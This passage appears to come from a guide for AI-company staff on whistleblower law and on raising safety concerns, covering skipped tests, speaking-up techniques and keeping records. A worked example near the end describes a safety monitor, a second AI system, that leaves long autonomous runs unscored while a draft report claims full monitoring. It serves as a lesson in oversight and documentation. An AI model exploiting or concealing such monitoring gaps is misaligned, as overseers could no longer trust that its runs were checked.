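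The reply works when a rule has been broken, but it doesn't help the same engineer with a danger that breaks no rule, the gap the "Right to Warn" signatories had complained about. The narrowing is real, but "illusion" is too strong a word for a law that gives safety staff rights they didn't have before.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry and job. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, it protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. Compliance clearly qualifies as such a colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or noncompliance with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. An employee who is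 reasonably mistaken is still protected, whether or not reporting such things is part of their job.

In many AI disputes the manager already knows the facts, but an employee who reports them can still be protected. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court of California held that a report of illegal activity is a protected disclosure even if the employer or agency receiving it already knew. The employee had complained to her employer about unpaid wages, and the employer fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The trial court ruled against the claim because she had complained to her employer and not to a government agency, and an appeals court agreed with the result before the Supreme Court reversed. So a tester who tells the director that skipping the test was illegal can still be protected even if the director was the one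 who skipped it.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who raises an AI safety concern about a legal decision, however dangerous, if the employee has no reasonable ground to think the decision is illegal.

### Federal law on fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, even if they report only to a supervisor. The report must concern certain kinds of fraud or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets. A safety concern can qualify if the company has misled its investors. For example, if a listed company had told shareholders that it tested every model for biological risks, an employee who told a manager that this was false might have a claim, but one who thought only that the testing was poor would not.

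The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay and much more time to sue, but an internal report alone doesn't qualify. The leading case is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2018. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, was dismissed after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. The Court held that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, which Somers hadn't done. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he couldn't use that law either.

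The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC early, which works against companies that want to hear about problems first. An employee who has reported to both the SEC and the employer can claim under Dodd-Frank even if the employer retaliated only because of the internal report. This applies only to concerns that involve securities law.

### Group complaints

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two testers who jointly complain to a director may therefore have protection that one tester complaining alone would lack. An individual can also qualify if they are raising a complaint for the group or trying to organise a group complaint.

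The complaint has to be connected to the employees' own interests as workers. In a 2004 case, *Orchard Park Health Care Center*, the National Labor Relations Board held that the law didn't protect nursing-home staff's call to a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called about the patients' conditions and not their own. A joint memo about a model's danger to the public could be unprotected for the same reason. The testers would have a better case if they also objected to something that affected them as workers, such as 80-hour weeks to meet the new launch date, or pressure to sign off on results they believed were incomplete.

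The Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, who has authority to do things such as hire, discipline or responsibly direct other employees, using independent judgement. The courts have also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the Act may not protect the person with the most standing to speak for a group. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 don't exclude supervisors or managerial employees.

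### How an employee proves retaliation

SB 53, section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley all use the contributing-factor test, which is easier on employees than the usual rules of American employment law. The steps come in this order:

1. *Protected disclosure.* The employee shows that the report had the content that the statute requires and went to a recipient whom it covers.
2. *Knowledge.* The employee shows that whoever made or influenced the decision knew about the report, or at least suspected it. This is where anonymous reporters can run into trouble.
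3. *Adverse action.* The employer did something harmful enough to count. Dismissal and demotion do. California courts generally look for a material effect on the job, so a cold tone in meetings would rarely be enough by itself.
4. *Causal link.* The employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in that action. It need not have been the main reason.
5. *The employer's burden.* The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons if the employee had never made the report.

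California's Supreme Court confirmed the last two steps for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling colours so that the company wouldn't have to buy them back from a retailer. Lawson made two anonymous reports to the company's ethics hotline and also confronted the supervisor. The company told the supervisor to stop but left him in charge of Lawson, whom it later dismissed, citing poor performance. A federal trial court ruled for the company because Lawson hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext, but the state Supreme Court held that he didn't have to show that. An employer with a genuine complaint about someone's work can still lose if the report also contributed to the dismissal and the employer can't prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

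In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that the employer acted with retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, had told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew his research, and the bank dismissed him soon afterwards. He won before a jury, an appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court's ruling revived his case. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, because the trial judge had let jurors count a report that tended to affect the decision to dismiss him, when the law requires that the report actually contributed to it.

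Since 2024, under Senate Bill 497, California has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of activity protected by section 98.6 of the Labor Code, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. Section 98.6 covers activity under the chapter that contains section 1102.5, but it doesn't name chapter 5.1, the new chapter that contains SB 53's whistleblower rules. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore probably can't use the presumption, but one who reports a violation of SB 53 can, by also relying on section 1102.5.

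An employee whom the company punishes after the 90 days, for example on day 120, can still win but has to prove the causal link without the presumption.

### The skipped test, as a violation and as a lawful decision

Suppose that on 2 March the tester writes to the director that nobody has run the biological weapons test on the new model and that the launch should wait. The company, a large frontier developer in California, launches on 11 March. On 20 April, 49 days after the message, the director takes the tester off launch evaluations and gives a low rating, which costs the tester a bonus. The director says this is because the tester missed two deadlines in January.

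First, assume the company's published framework required the test for every new model. The company broke SB 53 by not following its framework, so the message discloses a legal violation. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect it, and section 1102.5 would do so even if the tester weren't a covered employee. The director already knew about the missing test, but after *Kolla's* that is no defence under section 1102.5. Knowledge of the report is easy to show because the tester addressed the message to the director. The lost bonus should count as an adverse action. Since 49 days is within the 90-day limit, the law presumes retaliation.

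The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the tester would have received the same rating and lost the same work anyway. A January note about the missed deadlines would help, as would similar ratings for colleagues who missed theirs. If nobody mentioned the deadlines until April, the company will probably struggle to prove this.

If the framework had left the choice of tests to the director, and no other law required this one, section 1102.5 would not apply. The tester could still rely on SB 53, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the launch posed a specific and substantial danger. A missing test is a weak basis for that belief, because it leaves the model's danger unknown and the company can reply that the previous model passed. The tester's case would be much stronger if the message had described early trials in which the model gave expert-level help that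 isn't available from public sources. If the disclosure qualifies, the remaining steps are the same as before, except that the tester has to prove the causal link without the section 1102.5 presumption. The tester could still use the timing as evidence.

If a product engineer had sent the same message in this second version, neither California law would be likely to help.

The difference between the two versions can also change. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If that summary implied that the company had run the biological test, it could be materially misleading, and anyone at the company who pointed this out to a manager would be reporting a violation. Conversely, SB 53 lets a company amend its framework so that it no longer requires a test, provided the company publishes a material change and its justification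 within 30 days. Before writing the message, the tester should check which version of the framework was in force.

### Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. An internal report is enough for protection, but the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. The directive is written around the designated channel, so whether an informal word with a line manager counts may depend on the member state's law.

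The directive makes retaliation easier for workers to prove than California law does. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the law presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. Unlike California's, this presumption has no 90-day limit.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, its term for large-scale dangers from such models. In the skipped-test case, a decision that broke no law in California might therefore breach the AI Act, and a tester in Paris could report it as a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The tester would still need to connect the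 missing test to a legal duty, because the directive doesn't protect purely ethical objections.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits companies to promoting a healthy "risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one:

- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
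- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so;
- staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

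The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists examples of how a company can promote a healthy risk culture, including surveying staff on whether they are comfortable raising concerns. The survey is a good idea because it could show a company why few people use its hotline, but a company could adopt some of the examples and leave out others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

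Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who tell their employer something they reasonably believe shows a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken rule or threaten 50 people. A tester who raises concerns about a lawful but dangerous launch may well be better protected in London than in San Francisco.

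### Congress and New York

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would fill much of the gap in American law. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports to a supervisor would count. The bill doesn't limit protection to safety staff or set a minimum number of victims. The bill was still pending in August 2026, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

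Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Its whistleblower rules could still survive, depending on the wording of the federal law, since Congress could treat them as employment law and leave them in place. Section 1102.5 looks safer because it is a general employment law.

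New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It has no whistleblower rules, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees in any industry who tell a supervisor about something they reasonably believe is either illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers former employees and many independent contractors. A product engineer who objects to the skipped test therefore has an argument in New York that they would lack in California, though they would still have to show that the danger was specific enough to qualify.

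### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

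*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

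Neither account mentions staff concerns, an anonymous channel or retaliation among these commitments. The January standards cover technical controls, and a company could apparently meet them without changing how it handles employees' reports. The new bodies might still help indirectly. A tester could take the skipped test to the internal team, which reports to the board committee and is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor could ask to see concerns staff had raised about a control. The companies could write both practices into their standards before the deadline, but the published terms don't require this, and the accord creates no new legal requirements that an employee could enforce.

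## How should the first informal conversation go?

In the skipped-test case, the tester wrote to the director on 2 March. Most people would talk to the director before writing, and usually they should. An AI safety concern often starts as an odd result or a missing step that someone notices but can't fully explain, and asking about it takes five minutes.

The director may know something that resolves the concern, such as that another team ran the biological weapons test in February and nobody updated the launch checklist. The tester can then go back to work, and nobody has to withdraw an accusation. If the test really is missing, the tester can ask who decided to skip it, since the director may only have made a recommendation to a vice-president who approves launches. Both of them can also still change their minds easily. A director who hasn't yet defended the decision in writing can agree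 to run part of the test without admitting a mistake, which becomes harder once Compliance is asking questions.

### A clear first statement

A good first statement covers what the speaker observed, what harm could follow, how sure the speaker is, what would change their mind, what decision they want, and by when. Hospitals teach something similar. MedPro Group, which insures doctors and hospitals, describes five steps: open the discussion, state the concern, state the problem, offer a solution and get agreement. This version leaves out how sure the speaker is, which matters at an AI company because the listener has often seen the same results and read them differently.

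Here is a vague version of the tester's concern:

> I'm a bit worried about the safety testing on this one. It feels like we're rushing.

And here is a clear one:

> We haven't run the biological weapons test on the new model. Last week I put 40 of the test questions to it, and I think 9 of the answers would help someone trying to make a weapon. The old model gave 2 like that. I'm only about 60% sure this is a real jump, because the sample is small and I graded the answers alone. If a second biologist read the nine and found most of them wrong, I'd drop the concern. Otherwise I think we should run the full test before the launch, which means delaying it by about two weeks. Could you raise this by Friday with whoever approves the launch?

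The director can answer the vague version with "we're all feeling the pressure", and the tester and director may leave with different ideas of what they discussed. If the tester gives the clear version, the director can dispute the grading, find a second biologist, or reply that the vice-president already knows. The tester could also ask what result would justify a delay. If the director says no result would, the tester should talk to someone else.

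Few people could produce all of this on the spot, and nobody should wait until they can before raising a concern. A good way to start is to ask, "Did we decide not to run the biological test, or is it still to come?"

### Why people say nothing

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The interviewees gave these reasons, often more than one each:

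| What they feared or expected | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| That nothing would change | 25% |
| Retaliation | 22.5% |
| Harm to someone else, such as an embarrassed boss | 20% |

Adjacent rows in this table differ by only one person, so the order means little. The researchers also recruited all the interviewees from part-time MBA classes at one university. But the list is useful because most of these fears are about everyday working life, and a company's ban on retaliation does little to address them. Colleagues may stop sharing information with someone who has a reputation as a complainer, and that person's work may then suffer. About a third of the interviewees also attributed their silence to their inexperience or low rank.

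Some interviewees stayed silent about the kind of problem an AI tester might notice. A man at a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". Others said they could speak up selectively, and most of these found it easier to discuss a specific task or project than the organisation in general. A tester therefore probably has a better chance raising a concern about a particular test on a particular model than saying that the company is racing.

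Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uneasy about raising it.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind this kind of silence. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, ran a survey to see whether other people held the same beliefs, and then used two further studies to develop measures of five of them. The measures helped to explain who stayed silent, even after the researchers had taken account of other known factors. A blog summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs, which in plain words are roughly these:

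- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, so criticising it means criticising the boss.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You don't go over the boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People can hold these beliefs without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson: "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". So a manager who has never punished anyone for speaking up may still hear few concerns.

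A private conversation with the director is easier than speaking in a launch review, partly because it doesn't break the rules against going over the boss's head or causing embarrassment. The rule that people need solid data before they speak up does the most harm in AI safety. A tester who waits for solid data on the biological risk would need results from the test that the director cancelled.

### Firmer wording at each step

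People who do raise a concern often only hint at it. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a NASA-funded study, Fischer asked 157 American airline pilots what they would say to correct a colleague's error in eight written scenarios. Captains mostly gave commands. First officers, who rank below them, mostly hinted, for example by remarking that a storm on the radar "looks mean". First officers were somewhat more direct when the danger was greater, but they still hinted most often.

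Graded assertiveness is a technique for going beyond hinting at a concern. The speaker starts gently and uses firmer words each time the other person fails to respond. Psych Safety's *PACE Assertiveness* traces one version, PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency), to crew resource management, the airlines' training in teamwork. In a medical example from RCEMLearning's *Communication PACE*, a nurse sees a patient's oxygen reading fall during a procedure and asks whether the doctor is happy with 85%. The doctor sees no problem, so the nurse says that the reading is falling and should be higher. When it reaches 80%, the nurse tells the doctor to stop. If the doctor still carries on, the nurse moves to the emergency step.

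American hospitals also teach CUS, short for *concerned*, *uncomfortable* and *safety*. *Tool: CUS*, a training page from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, tells staff to say that they are concerned, then why they are uncomfortable, and then, if nothing has changed, that there is a safety issue. If the other person still doesn't acknowledge the problem, someone should notify a supervisor.

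The version that fits office work best is probably ARCC, which the Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) summarises as ask, request, concern and chain of command. The tester could use it like this:

1. *Ask a question.* "Did we decide not to run the biological test?"
2. *Request a change.* "Could we get a second biologist to grade my 40 answers before Friday?"
3. *State a concern.* "I'm concerned that we're about to launch without knowing whether this model can help someone make a weapon."
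4. *Use the chain of command.* "I think the vice-president needs to know this before approving the launch, so I'm going to raise it with her tomorrow. Do you want to come?"

A concern can be worded as a command, an appeal to a shared duty or a hint. When Fischer asked 63 pilots to rate different ways of correcting an error, they rated commands lower than appeals to a shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", even when the risk was high. They rated any wording higher when it came with a reason. They also rated hints highly, perhaps because they read them in writing, where a hint is hard to miss. Hints are easier to miss in a busy room. The cancer staff in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study, often used questions and gestures to point out an error, and their colleagues didn't always notice.

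The speaker also needs to know when to take the concern to a supervisor. Under the two-challenge rule, which began in aviation, a person voices a concern at least twice and goes to a supervisor if there is still no adequate answer. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* recommends reserving the rule for situations where someone may be at high risk of harm. Going to a supervisor can be unpleasant even when it works. APSF (2013), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, describes a nurse who questioned a cancer doctor's chemotherapy order. The doctor dismissed the concern, so the nurse asked the head of the department, who told the doctor to use the correct protocol. The doctor then berated the nurse. The department head backed the nurse, the hospital reprimanded the doctor, and an apology eventually followed.

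These techniques need some adjustment for an AI company. A nurse may have two minutes to act on a reading that everyone agrees is bad, while the tester has nine days and a result that competent people interpret differently, so each step needs a date. If the tester asks on Monday, it would be sensible to talk to the vice-president by Thursday. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* advises that everyone in the organisation should be able to recognise the key words, but at a company that has never agreed on them, colleagues may not recognise "I'm uncomfortable" as a warning. The words can also lose their effect if people use them about every weak result.

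Some disagreements should end after the first or second step. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, it asks them to accept that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. The tester can reasonably stop there if they have also checked that the person who approved the launch knew the test was missing.

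### Trials of speaking-up training

Researchers have tested whether medical staff can learn to speak up, with mostly disappointing results. In the best-known null result, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before a simulated operation (35 people) or after it (36 people). During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. From the videos, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations. Only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist, according to a review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*.

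A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The anaesthetists said that having a set form of words and getting a second opinion helped them speak up. The obstacles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience, and a 50-minute workshop is unlikely to remove either.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe compare this trial with one by Pian-Smith and colleagues, in which anaesthetists did speak up more after a similar workshop. But Pian-Smith's team had told participants they would get chances to practise speaking up, so the result is better evidence that people can use the technique when they expect to need it than that they will use it on an ordinary day.

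Practice may help more than instruction. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) followed 22 trainees through a week of simulations. A randomly chosen half also had a lesson on speaking up. Both groups improved over the week, and the lesson made no significant difference to how well they spoke up. The study had no group that skipped the simulations, so the trainees may just have got used to them. In a Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues, 54 operating-room staff trained in a simulation and 31 watched videos. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a review, reports that neither method significantly raised psychological safety (the shared belief that people can speak up without punishment or humiliation). The simulation group reported more willingness to speak up, but a questionnaire can't show whether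 they would do so at work.

A longer programme had somewhat better results. *The Impact of a 22-Month Multistep Implementation Program on Speaking-Up Behavior* (Walther, Schick and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly two years of online courses, simulations and lectures in the anaesthesia department of a Swiss hospital. Before each anaesthetic, the most senior person present also invited the team to speak up. Among 34 staff surveyed before and after the programme, scores improved on two of three questions. There was no control group, and staff knew what their head of department wanted to hear. In a separate survey of 65 staff at the end, 58% still said they had withheld at least one concern in the previous four weeks.

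Those 65 people also said what had held them back. Thirty-five per cent couldn't predict how the other person would react, 31% thought speaking up would be ineffective, and 29% were unsure of the risk to the patient. Only 12% had trouble finding the right tone. If AI staff are at all similar, better phrasing would help with one of the smaller obstacles.

*Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found most of the results inconclusive. The great majority of the studies measured people's perceptions, or their behaviour in a simulation or classroom, rather than whether they spoke up at work. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study of senior obstetricians, criticises such research for concentrating on making junior staff braver and neglecting how their leaders keep them quiet.

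An employee can still reasonably use the six-part statement, because it takes little effort and makes the problem easier to check. An afternoon workshop on speaking up is unlikely to change much unless managers also respond differently.

### What a conversation can cost

In California a spoken warning to a manager can be a protected disclosure, but a tester who gets a bad rating seven weeks later may have to prove that the warning happened, which is hard if nobody wrote it down. A short follow-up note removes much of this difficulty.

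People can also honestly remember the same conversation differently. The tester may recall asking for a delay, while the director recalls a chat about workload. This is much more likely after the vague version of the statement than the clear one.

Talking first also warns a manager who turns out to be hostile. The director could move the tester to another project, restrict access to the trial results, or rush the launch decision.

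A friendly manager may still fail to follow up. The director says "good point, I'll look into it", the tester leaves relieved, and nine days pass without an answer. To avoid this, the tester can ask before leaving the room when to expect one.

### Alone or with a colleague

It usually makes sense to show the evidence to one trusted colleague before talking to the manager. A second biologist might spot that the tester graded three of the nine answers too generously, and it is better to learn that from a friend than from the manager. The colleague may also have had the same worry for weeks. Many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed believed that their co-workers shared their concerns.

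Two people who raise a concern together are harder to dismiss than one, and both can later say what the manager was told. In the United States, labour law may also protect a joint complaint about working conditions. But a manager who expected a quick chat and is met by four people may feel ambushed and start defending the decision. Two people are probably enough, and the manager should know in advance what they want to discuss.

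Sometimes the tester should go alone, for instance if the colleague who checked the grading is on a work visa or up for promotion and would rather stay out of it. The tester can then say that someone else has checked the grading, but should name them only with their permission.

### When to skip the conversation

Some concerns should go straight to a formal channel or a lawyer. An engineer who saw a colleague copy confidential files shouldn't ask the colleague about it, because the colleague could delete the copies. For the same reason, an employee who suspects their manager shouldn't raise the concern with that manager. An employee who has watched a manager punish someone else for a similar concern also has good reason to go elsewhere. So does anyone who needs to stay anonymous, which is nearly impossible after a face-to-face talk. There is also little point in a third conversation with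 a manager who has understood the concern and given a final answer.

OpenAI's policy doesn't require staff to try their manager first, and they can also report to an outside authority without telling the company beforehand.

If a model is already causing harm, the first call should go to whoever can restrict it or switch it off. The tester can explain to the director afterwards.

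## What should an employee check and write down beforehand?

A conversation with a manager leaves no record unless someone writes it down. What an employee may write down, keep or show to others depends partly on the law and partly on documents they signed when they joined, often without reading them closely.

### What to read first

An employee should first read the confidentiality agreement. It probably defines confidential information so broadly that almost any test result counts, so the exceptions are the useful part. The employee should check whether the agreement allows reports to government agencies and whether it requires telling the company first. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who believed that going to a government channel would have breached the agreements they had signed. Many people probably believe this,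 and it is often wrong. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to adopt rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports that the act protects.

Next, read the equity and severance terms. Much of an AI employee's pay is in shares or similar units, and they can be hard to sell while the company is private. The questions to answer are:

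- Can the company cancel or buy back units that have already vested, and at what price?
- Does dismissal "for cause" change this, and how does the contract define cause?
- Who decides whether a former employee may take part in the sales where staff turn units into cash?
- Does the contract oblige the employee to sign something else on leaving, and can they see it now?

The employee should then read the rules on sensitive information and approved messaging tools. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes using non-approved communication channels, mishandling restricted data and taking its documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". Staff who work with outside evaluators need to be especially clear about what they may share. In the dispute over its October 2026 dismissals, OpenAI cited "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers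 in dispute over AI risks*), but *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, described policies that were "being developed in real time". If a rule is unclear, it helps to ask the person in charge of it a narrow question in writing, such as "May I send the evaluator the full transcripts, or only the summary?", and keep the answer.

Finally, the employee should check whether the concern fits a category that the law protects. In California this mostly depends on whether they are a covered employee, whether they can name a rule the company may have broken, and whether the law protects reports to the person they plan to tell. AIWI's *Contact Hub* suggests that a company could be liable under existing laws, such as those on computer crime, if it knows people are misusing its models and doesn't put reasonable safeguards in place. This is optimistic, since those laws mostly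 target the person who breaks into the computer. But finding a plausible rule and naming it in the first written message takes little effort and could later decide whether section 1102.5 applies.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows why the equity terms matter. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that, according to the Vox report quoted by Futurism, forbade them from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

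Staff could easily have missed this when they joined. Their original terms required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader might have thought it harmless. The document they received on leaving also contained the ban on criticism and a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself. Some people had only seven days to sign it. The company could also exclude former employees from the sales where units were exchanged for cash, so even those who kept their units might have been unable to sell them.

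Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. On 23 May 2024, about a week after Vox published its first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Early reports had described the money as already lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the clawback terms. Business Insider reported that Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them. The signature shows that the terms had gone through the company's top management, though it doesn't prove that Altman had read them.

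OpenAI also told CNBC that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". If an employee had negotiated an exit in which they and the company promised not to criticise each other, that clause would still bind both.

According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, Anthropic has dropped its non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had made staff give up whistleblower rewards and get consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues note that the complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. A company can still offer a departing employee money for a promise not to criticise its lawful decisions in public. An employee who gets such an offer should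 have a lawyer read it before signing. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for this.

### What makes a record useful

A record made at the time helps when someone who wasn't at a conversation has to decide whose memory of it is right. American courts generally allow a witness who can no longer remember an event well to read out a note they made while it was fresh in their memory. A summary written months later, once a dispute has begun, is much weaker evidence.

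Each entry needs a date and time, what the writer saw, who they told, and what that person answered. Guesses belong in the record too, if the writer labels them as guesses. A colleague can check a statement like "The results table has no scores for 420 runs." But "the team is hiding the bad runs" is an accusation, and if it is wrong, it will make the rest of the record less believable. The writer should also include facts that count against them. If there is a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will probably get to read the whole record, so it is best to write it as though the manager will see it one day.

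A sensible time to start keeping notes is when the employee first raises a concern that could affect a launch or another important decision. The manager may well be keeping notes of the same conversation. Employees don't need to log every doubtful remark, which would take a lot of time and make colleagues wary.

### Five entries about missing monitoring

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company is checking tests in which a new model works alone on long tasks. A monitor, which is a second AI system, is supposed to read the record of each run and score it for signs of dangerous behaviour. These are the evaluator's notes:

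> *6 April, 16:40.* I checked the monitor's output for this week's long-task tests. The results table lists 1,200 runs, of which 780 have a monitor score and 420 don't. According to the draft safety report (version 3, section 4), all test runs were monitored. I don't know why the scores are missing. I opened 30 of the 420 and all had lasted more than two hours, so my guess is that the monitor skips long runs.

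> *7 April, 11:30.* I talked to Joanna Pike, my manager, in her office from about 11:00 to 11:15. Nobody else was there. I told her about the 420 runs and the sentence in the report. She said the monitoring team knew about a length limit and planned to fix it after the launch. I asked if the people at the launch review on 15 April knew. She wasn't sure, and said she would ask Sam Odell, who runs monitoring.

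> *7 April, 12:10.* I emailed Joanna: "Thanks for talking this morning. As I understand it, 420 of this week's 1,200 long-task runs have no monitor score, possibly because of a length limit, but the draft safety report says we monitored all of them. You said you'd ask Sam whether the launch reviewers know. I'd like us to monitor the missing runs or correct the report before 15 April. Could you let me know by Friday? Please tell me if I've got anything wrong."

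> *9 April, 17:20.* Sam replied, copying Joanna. 60 of the 420 runs crashed before the model did anything, so there was nothing to monitor. I checked and he's right. I should have looked for that. The other 360 were over the length limit. He can run the monitor on the saved records, but won't finish before the 15th. Joanna hasn't said yet what the reviewers know.

> *14 April, 10:05.* Joanna told me she has spoken to the chair of the launch review. Version 5 of the report now says that 780 of 1,140 runs were monitored (I checked just now). Sam expects to finish the other 360 by 23 April. I said I thought the launch should wait for them. Joanna disagrees, because nothing in the first 780 looked bad. I told her the long runs might be different, and that I'd email the chair today to say so.

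The email of 7 April is the most valuable of the five. It took a few minutes to write and contains no accusation. It gave Joanna a chance to correct a misunderstanding, and her reply corrected the evaluator's own figure. It also shows what Joanna knew and when, which an employee has to prove in a retaliation case. If she hadn't answered, her silence wouldn't have meant that she agreed, but she could hardly have said later that nobody told her.

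The email may also matter legally, because publishing the claim about full monitoring could have violated SB 53's rule against misleading statements. The evaluator didn't need to mention the law to point out the error.

These notes contain test results and the contents of a draft report, so they should stay in the evaluator's work account.

### Recordings and messages

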